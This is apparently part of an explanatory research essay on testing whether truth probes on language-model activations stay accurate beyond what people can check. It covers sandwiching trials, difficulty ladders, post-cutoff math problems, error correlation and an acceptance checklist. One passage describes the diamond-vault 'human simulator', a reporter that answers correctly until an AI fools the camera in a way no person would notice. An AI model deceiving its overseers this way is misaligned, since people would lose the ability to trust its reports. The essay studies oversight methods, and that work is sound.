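In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the report on the diamond vault, proposed a design called sandwiching. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) developed it into an experimental procedure. The model is more capable than a group of non-experts but less capable than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without consulting experts or anything experts have written. When they are convinced they have succeeded, the experts mark the results. The researchers can then revise the method and try again. The goal is a method that works on the first attempt, because people will eventually need it for cases that no expert can mark.

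Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version with a 52-billion-parameter chat model. The non-experts answered exam questions from MMLU and questions about a story of roughly 5,000 words, and they had five minutes for each story question.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| Non-experts with the model | 75% | 77% |
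| Weighted vote of four non-experts with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The non-experts and the model did better together than either did alone, but the non-experts were poor judges of when they were right. On 84 of the 100 exam questions, the weighted vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, yet only 81% of those answers were correct. Some participants accepted false claims because the model stated them confidently.

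The trial was also easier than real use in that participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which strategies worked. A team working on truly hard questions gets no such feedback and has to decide for itself when its method is good enough.

To run this test on a probe, volunteers using only web search could label the easy claims about soldiers, fit the probe, and choose its prompt, layer and cut-off. Before the archivist marks the results, the volunteers should write down how accurate they expect the probe to be. If they predict 90% and the archivist finds 70%, the team has learned that it can't yet judge how accurate its own probes are. For the untraceable soldiers, it will have only a prediction to rely on, because nobody can check the results.

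Each time the team revises the method after seeing the archivist's marks, some expert knowledge gets into it. The team should therefore keep a second set of cases that experts have settled, preferably from another field such as medicine, and test the method on them only once.

A good result would show that labels from people with little knowledge can produce a probe that works on questions only experts can answer. But a probe that follows expert opinion would also pass, so the result would not show that the probe works where experts are wrong.

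### A ladder of difficulty

A team with cases at several levels of difficulty can measure how accuracy falls from one level to the next, as Poulis and colleagues did by adding steps to claims about cities. Two very different probes can produce the same accuracy curve, so extending the curve is not a reliable way to predict a probe's accuracy beyond the last level that anyone can check.

Two probes could have the same accuracy at four levels of increasing difficulty (98%, 95%, 90% and 85%) for different reasons. The first tracks the truth, but its accuracy falls because the model encodes harder answers more weakly. The second tracks popular belief, which is wrong about 2%, 5%, 10% and 15% of the claims. At a fifth level, where popular belief is wrong about half of the claims, the first probe might still be right 78% of the time, while the second would be right 50% of the time.

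The two probes make different mistakes, however. Out of 100 claims at the fourth level, people misjudge 15:

| Probe | Mistakes on the 15 claims people misjudge | Mistakes on the other 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a weakening truth signal | About 2 | About 13 |
| Follows popular belief | 15 | 0 |

A team should record both the right answer for each claim and what people believe about it. If the probe's mistakes are concentrated on claims that people get wrong, its accuracy will probably fall sharply as popular belief becomes less reliable.

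A probe's accuracy can fall gradually as questions get harder, with the right pattern of mistakes, and still drop suddenly on questions nobody can check. In the diamond vault example, a human simulator, which reports what a person would believe, answers correctly until an AI fools the camera in a way no person would recognise. That case would not appear at any difficulty level people can check.

### Questions settled after the model's training data ends

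A third test can go beyond what experts knew at the time. The team takes a model whose training data ends on a known date, has the probe score questions that were still open on that date, and compares the scores with the answers once somebody has found them.

Mathematics supplied many such questions in 2026. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, reports that AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. Suppose a team fits a probe to an older model's activations on true and false textbook statements. It then turns 32 of the solved problems into statements such as "every even number has this property", and the probe is right on 22 of them. With p = 22/32, n = 32 and z = 1.96, a standard 95% interval (the Wilson interval) for the probe's accuracy is

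[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

which runs from about 51% to 82%. The probe could be barely better than a coin toss or quite good.

A coin toss is also too weak a baseline. Mathematicians usually conjecture what they expect to be true, so most of the answers may be "true". *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined 372 problems on which OpenAI released results in October 2026, and only 78 of the results (21%) were counterexamples. If a fifth of the 32 statements turned out false, always answering "true" would get about 26 right and beat the probe.

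The team can avoid this problem by testing equal numbers of true and false statements. With 78 of each, 107 right answers out of 156 would give about the same accuracy as before, but the interval would narrow to 61–75%. Answering "true" every time would score only 50%.

False statements that experts believed are especially useful for testing whether a probe tracks truth or expert opinion. In 1946 Paul Erdős made a conjecture about how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model found a counterexample in May 2026. A probe that tracks expert opinion would probably have classified the conjecture as true. The Riemann hypothesis is much less useful for this test because most mathematicians expected it to be true.

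The team should fix its list of questions and store the scores before the answers arrive, so that it can't choose convenient questions afterwards. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) could serve as the list because the edition is dated, the problems are stated exactly, and resolved problems from earlier editions remain available. Only 148 of the 500 entries have separately dated notes on their status, so the team would still need to check that each problem was open when the model's training data ended.

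A fixed list still leaves some bias, because the team can score the probe only on questions that somebody has answered. OpenAI gave its agents 4,000 problems to get results on those 372. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that the company has not released data on which problems the agents could not solve. If the settled problems were easier, the probe's accuracy on them will overstate its accuracy on the others.

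Larger collections exist, but they need more cleaning. Left to Solve, a website where volunteers set AI agents to work on open problems, reported 2,616 solutions within days of its launch in November 2026. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*, Lean checks each proof, but some proofs answer a wrongly formulated version of the question. The website puts those in a separate category. A team that overlooked this could mark the probe wrong about one statement because of a proof of a different statement.

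### What a failure would mean

The 22 right answers out of 32 have at least two explanations. The older model's activations might contain the answers to only 12 of the questions. A perfect probe would then get those 12 right and guess about half of the other 20 correctly, for a total of about 22. Or the activations might contain all 32 answers, and the probe might misread ten of them because it failed to transfer.

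The first explanation is quite plausible for famous conjectures. Before anyone proves a theorem, a model's training text may contain little about its truth except opinions and partial results. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's results took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation, whereas a probe reads activations from a single pass over the statement.

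An in-task probe, trained on some of the settled statements and tested on the rest, can help tell the two explanations apart. Thirty-two statements are too few for this, but a few hundred might be enough.

Questions about the past can give a clearer result. Suppose an archive opens a collection of sealed personnel files after the model's training cutoff. The training data may have included the soldiers' published letters and their ships' newsletters, so the model could have learned the answers even though no labeller could confirm them. If the probe failed on questions that these files answer, that would be stronger evidence against it than a failure on conjectures.

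Bowkis and colleagues suggest using weaker models with earlier cut-off dates, because more questions have been settled since those dates. But a weaker model probably holds fewer of the answers, so using one enlarges the sample while making a probe's failure harder to interpret.

### Agreement between sources with different errors

A team can still compare the probe's output with other sources on cases that will never be settled. A moderately accurate probe can add information on these cases, even if it is less accurate than the people it assists.

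Suppose half of the claims in a hard set are true, human judges are right about 70% of them and the probe is right about 65%. Each is equally accurate on true and false claims, and their errors are independent. They agree on 56% of the claims, and when they agree, they are right

(0.70 × 0.65) ÷ (0.70 × 0.65 + 0.30 × 0.35) = 81%

of the time. When they disagree, the judges are right only 56% of the time. The probe should never overrule the judges, but it separates their more reliable verdicts from those that need further investigation. If the probe simply followed what the judges believe, it would agree with them every time and add nothing.

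Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, tested whether a probe and a model's own answers complement each other in this way. They combined the two probabilities as

λ × probe's probability + (1 − λ) × model's probability

and used 500 labelled examples from each dataset to choose λ. With GPT-J, a model from 2021, the combination helped noticeably on science questions but hardly at all on two other datasets:

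| Dataset | Asking the model | Probe | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| CREAK (factual claims) | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

On SciQ and BoolQ, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. In each case, the probe had trained on the same dataset it was tested on, so these results show that the probe and the model can make different errors but don't establish that they will on harder questions.

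Agreement on the hard set can't show by itself whether errors are independent. If two sources are each right with probability p, and their errors have a correlation of r, then

chance that both are right = p² + r × p(1 − p)

chance that both are wrong = (1 − p)² + r × p(1 − p)

| Accuracy of each source | Correlation of errors | How often they agree | How often they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
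| 95% | 0 | 90% | 99.7% |
| 70% | 0.76 | 90% | 72% |
| 70% | 0 | 58% | 84% |

A team without correct answers can't tell the first two rows apart, because both pairs agree on about 90% of the cases. Yet that agreement is almost conclusive evidence in one row and nearly worthless in the other.

Shared training data makes the second row a serious possibility. The model learned from human-written text, so a common human mistake may appear in the judges' verdicts, the model's answers and the probe's scores. A second model from another company was probably trained on many of the same websites. A second probe trained on the same easy labels can also repeat the first one's mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues add that a group of results can be linked even when no two of them are correlated.

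The team can measure how correlated the errors are on the archivist's cases, but the correlation may be higher on harder cases, where people and models may rely on the same popular story. The best source to check against is one that neither the model nor the judges have seen, such as a ship's pay ledger that nobody has digitised. The team would probably learn more from checking a few dozen hard claims against the ledger than from adding several probes trained on the same labels.

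### A checklist for accepting a probe's verdicts

Someone who has to decide whether to accept a probe's verdicts, such as a manager reviewing a safety report, can ask for evidence on each of the five conditions for transfer. Evidence that all five hold doesn't establish that the probe is accurate on cases nobody can check. It may be enough for deciding which reports an expert reads first, but releasing a dangerous system on the probe's verdict alone would need much stronger evidence.

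| Condition | Evidence to ask for | Reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents the answer | An account of how the information could have reached the model, and results on questions settled after its training data ended | The answer probably left no trace in the training data, or would take long reasoning to work out |
| A simple probe can read it | The score of a probe trained with correct labels on the hardest settled cases | Even that probe is close to guessing |
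| The model encodes easy and hard answers in the same way | Accuracy at each level of difficulty, and on expert-settled cases that the team tried only once, next to the accuracy it predicted | Accuracy drops sharply at the last checkable level, or the prediction was far too high |
| The easy labels single out truth | Results on claims that most people or most experts got wrong, and the correlation between the probe's errors and theirs | The probe is right only where people are right |
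| The concept has a definite answer | Separate verdicts from several people who know all the facts of a sample of unusual cases | They still disagree, and the probe gives those cases confident scores |
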